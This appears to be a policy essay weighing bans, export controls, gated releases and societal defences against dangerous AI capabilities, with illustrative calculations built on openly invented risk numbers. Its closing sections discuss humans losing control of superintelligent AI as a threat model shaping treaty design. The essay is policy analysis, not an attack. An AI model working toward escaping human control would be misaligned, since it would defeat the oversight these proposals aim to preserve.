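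Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also weakens their claim about counting. They want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". If officials can track chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could probably track many of them well enough to enforce a limit. But a limit would be harder to enforce in one respect, because inspectors would also need access to the chips China makes for itself.

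There is some support for the claim that treaties restrain democracies more than other states. Lamberth and Scharre note that domestic institutions can make a democracy more likely to keep complying after its opponent has stopped. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, had a similar effect. According to Péczeli, the United States and Britain did not build all the ships the treaty allowed, which made it harder to deter Japan in the 1930s. But she adds that tight budgets had limited shipbuilding before the treaty did.

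Democracies can also leave a treaty when a rival cheats. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and withdrew in 2019. AI can change a lot in five years, so an AI agreement would need to let members withdraw sooner.

Dodge and Hochberg support chip controls, which are themselves a form of partial containment. They admit that enforcement is leaky and cite estimates that the West's chokepoints have a "half-life" of five to ten years, so they accept that a measure can be worthwhile even if it only slows a rival. They would use the time to get further ahead, and they consider "going as quickly as possible" the only plausible way for the United States to keep its advantage. Other supporters of the controls may want something different. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former board member of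 OpenAI, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there was "very little agreement" on what the controls were for. Governments that disagree about the purpose will also disagree about whether a delay was long enough.

### Using the delay to build defences

Toner would use the time to prepare for attacks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she criticised the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass harm, but objects that such a plan has to restrict a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, and that the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling.

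She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time. Her argument does not apply to controls on frontier AI, which keeps requiring enormous numbers of chips as it advances.

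Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the spread and by predicting earlier which abilities are coming. So despite her title, Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread, including keeping new frontier models private for months or years. During the buffer, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, plan how to recover from a large cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

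Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent. Adaptation makes each person who has the capability less dangerous, whereas containment reduces how many people have it. Some adaptation uses AI. For example, *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) recommends models that learn what normal activity looks like and quickly flag anything unusual, such as a phishing email or a malicious DNA design.

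Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more sceptical of containment. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that containment depends on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training cheap could defeat it. They expect containment to gain a few months at most. Defences spread across many institutions would not all fail at once, and would also help against attackers who never used AI.

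Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years anyone has been able to download software that finds security flaws faster than any human. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. This is more encouraging for large software companies than for a small hospital, which may not install a patch even when one exists. Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals among the places at real risk.

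They also explain convincingly why governments neglect defences. An American president can restrict a few companies by order, whereas better defences need new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. This is a problem for Toner's proposal too, because a delay achieves little if nobody uses it to improve defences. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported were still unpatched in November. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that trying to keep models from bad actors may take money and attention away from repairing weak systems.

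Toner admits that defences might not be ready in time, especially if several new dangers arrived within a few years. She also excludes the danger that humans lose control of AI, since societies have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Many supporters of an outright ban worry mainly about this danger.

### The attractions of a clear ban

Complete bans are easy to understand, and Lamberth and Scharre find that they have generally had better compliance in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. A soldier who sees gas knows that somebody has broken the rule, without having to ask what the target was, as they would with a bomber. A ban also makes it easier to stigmatise a weapon, and one ban can lead to another. The campaign against landmines probably made the later treaty on cluster munitions possible.

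This evidence may exaggerate the advantage of a ban. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and those are the weapons that governments are most willing to ban completely. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted complicated limits on missiles they valued highly. Those agreements were easier to keep than rules for a battlefield because they had only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime.

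Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to ban superintelligence before "another warning shot". An earlier article in Persuasion, *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, argues that export controls and pre-release tests fall far short because the leading companies are openly trying to build AI that could overpower a state.

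A ban on superintelligence would be less clear in practice than a ban on gas or mines. Inspectors could not recognise a superintelligent system until somebody had built one, so the treaty would have to forbid something measurable that comes earlier, such as training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would argue about the number, and would have to lower it as algorithms improved. They would also argue about inspections, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests.

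Stigma doesn't require as precise a definition of superintelligence as a ban does. If most people came to regard building superintelligence as disgraceful, companies that now announce it as a goal might find it harder to recruit staff and raise money, though the stigma would have little effect on a secret government laboratory.

### The complaint that containment is unfair

Partial containment allows some countries and organisations to have technology that it denies to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos. The Stimson Center warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such rules burden people who have done nothing wrong to stop a few who might do harm.

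The objection is partly moral, but unfairness also has practical consequences. Export controls depend on countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, through which smuggled goods may pass, and a government that resents the rules has less reason to search cargoes. Nearly every state joined the nuclear treaty even though it is unequal, but the treaty offered its members civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbours, while the American chip controls offer their targets nothing.

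China is the most important case, because a ban on frontier development would need its consent. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, says Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Chinese state media described it as a ploy to hold China back. The suspicion was understandable, because Amodei had also advocated blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

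Dodge and Hochberg fear the reverse, that a slowdown would help China catch up. These fears can't both be right, but either is enough to prevent an agreement. Chip controls may give Washington something to trade for a ban, but they also make Beijing more suspicious of a ban.

A ban sets the same rule for everyone, but its effects may still be unequal. If all countries stopped training larger models tomorrow, the United States would keep most of the world's AI chips and the best existing models. Governments could make either a ban or partial containment less unfair by offering something in return. Belfield proposes giving chips to countries that accept oversight, and developers could give foreign hospitals and banks early access to defensive tools. Unfairness matters least as an objection to rules aimed at armed groups, because few governments would openly defend a terrorist group's right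 to a dangerous model.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show which assumptions matter, but not how large the real risk is. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rightly warns against "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. All the probabilities and costs below are invented.

Suppose that 40 states and groups hold a dangerous capability, and that each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

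Yearly risk = 1 − (1 − chance per holder)^(number of holders)

This gives 33 per cent with 40 holders and 5 per cent with five. Containment therefore prevents most of the danger, even though it fails to stop five holders.

Sceptics can object that the five who get through will be the most determined, so the next table gives each of them a 10 per cent chance and keeps the other 35 at 1 per cent.

| Who holds the capability | Yearly risk |
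|---|---|
| 40 holders at 1% each | 33% |
| 5 holders at 1% each | 5% |
| 35 holders at 1% and 5 at 10% | 58% |
| Only the 5 determined holders | 41% |
| Only the 35 others | 30% |

Keeping out the 35 less dangerous holders now lowers the risk only from 58 to 41 per cent. Keeping out the five determined ones instead would lower it to 30 per cent. Each determined holder adds about as much risk as ten of the others, so the number of countries denied a technology is a poor measure of how much the risk has fallen.

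The objection assumes that the most determined actors are also the most able to get around the controls. North Korea fits that description fairly well, but a small terrorist cell may be very determined and still unable to train a model or build a missile engine. Withholding a finished product from such a cell can work better than one would expect from the 41 per cent figure, as long as nobody publishes the product or gives it away.

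### Adding delay and defences

Containment may last only a few years. In the simpler case of 40 holders at 1 per cent each, suppose controls keep the number to five for three years and then fail completely. Suppose too that better defences would take three years to build and cut each holder's chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

| Policy | Risk over five years |
|---|---|
| No controls and no new defences | 87% |
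| New defences only | 72% |
| Three years of controls only | 62% |
| Both | 21% |

Controls alone prevent many catastrophes during the delay, but the yearly risk then returns to 33 per cent. Defences alone arrive too late to help in the first three years. Together they reduce the risk far more than either does alone, which is the best argument for Toner's approach. The table assumes that controls do not slow the work on defences. If they deprived defenders of money or useful models, as the Stimson Center fears, the last figure would be higher.

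Defences look even better when a few holders are much more dangerous than the rest. In the case with a yearly risk of 58 per cent, defences that cut every holder's chance by nine-tenths would reduce the risk to 8 per cent without keeping anyone out. Real defences might not work so well against the most determined attackers, who would probably try to get around them.

### The costs of complying and the gains from cheating

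Partial containment and a ban both burden those who obey. An article in Lawfare warns that licensing could stifle innovation and weaken American companies, and that rules on release would miss dangers from models used only inside a company. A ban is usually the heavier burden, because everyone gives up the technology's useful applications as well as its dangerous ones.

To compare these burdens with the risk, we can count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points. With no rule and 40 holders, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the expected loss is 33 points a year. If containment places a burden of 3 points on those who comply and leaves a risk worth 5, the total is 8. A ban that everyone obeyed would impose a burden of 5 points and leave no risk, so it would be slightly better.

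Now suppose that one state might secretly break the ban. It would have the same 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, worth 1 point, and would also gain an advantage over everyone who had complied:

Yearly loss under a ban = 5 + chance of a cheater × (loss from the cheater's advantage + 1)

The ban is better than containment only while this total stays below 8.

| Loss from the cheater's advantage | Highest chance of cheating at which a ban is no worse than containment |
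|---|---|
| 2 points | 100% |
| 20 points | 14% |
| 60 points | 5% |

If the forbidden thing gives a cheater little advantage, a ban can survive almost any amount of cheating. Chemical weapons fit this case because armies with better weapons can do without them. If a lone cheater could dominate everyone else, even a small chance of cheating makes containment the better choice. At 60 points, a ban becomes worse than no rule once the chance of cheating passes 46 per cent. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore persuasive if AI gives its owner a large and lasting advantage and cheating is hard to detect. Daley similarly expects the leading country to refuse monitoring if it thinks its lead could become permanent.

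Verification strengthens the case for a ban by making undetected cheating less likely. A quick response also strengthens it by reducing what a cheater gains, for example if the other members can resume their own work within weeks. Containment depends less on either, because the main powers keep the technology and a newcomer does not gain a monopoly.

A ban also has to reach the holders whom containment would leave alone. If those five ignored it, the risk would still be 5 points and the burden would be higher, even without counting any advantage they gained. Such a ban would make sense only if stigma, inspections or the threat of punishment made some of them less likely to use the capability.

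Some dangers justify neither partial containment nor a ban. If each of the 40 holders had only a one in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 2 per cent a year, and containment would cost 3 points, more than it could save. Even against a larger danger, controls may not be worthwhile if they hardly work. Keeping out five of the original 40 holders would lower the risk from 33 to 30 per cent, which barely covers the cost. Trying to stop people from using a model that anyone can already download would probably do even less, so the money would be better spent on defences.

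### Many small harms or one great one

Some harm grows in proportion to the number of states or groups that have the technology. If each of 40 criminal gangs does $10 million of damage a year with an AI hacking tool, the total is $400 million. Keeping the tool from one gang prevents $10 million of that damage, whatever the others do, so a rule that stops most gangs is clearly useful even if it never stops them all. The same is broadly true of armed groups' drones.

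Other harm needs only one holder. An engineered virus could spread around the world from a single laboratory, and a second release might add little to the damage. Partial containment can still help against such a danger. In the calculation with 40 equal holders, any one of them could cause the catastrophe, and containment still cut the risk from 33 to 5 per cent. The benefit depends on how likely each holder is to cause it. If each had a 50 per cent chance, reducing their number from 40 to five would lower the yearly risk only from almost 100 to 97 per cent, and a ban that stopped everyone would be worth much more than containment.

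A pandemic made with AI's help seems closer to the case in which containment works. Many people might eventually be able to get such help, but probably very few would want to start a pandemic, and most of those would still fail in the laboratory. Each delay or added obstacle reduces the danger. Screening DNA orders and preparing vaccines would help against everyone, including any group that already had a model.

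People disagree much more about superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues that building it anywhere would threaten people everywhere, and therefore calls for a global treaty. If nearly every such project would end in disaster, limiting the technology to two or three careful companies would achieve little. If each company had only a 1 per cent chance of losing control, having three companies instead of 40 would remove most of the risk. The choice between a ban and containment depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth, and no experiment can settle that.

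The same disagreement affects how likely governments are to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg assume that a cheater would gain power from advanced AI. But a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligent system would gain nothing by building one in secret, because it would be among the victims. If every capable government believed this, a ban would be much easier to keep. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, nevertheless says that the treaty's stability depends on verifying that all parties comply. This is sensible because a single government that thought it could control the system would still have a strong reason to cheat.
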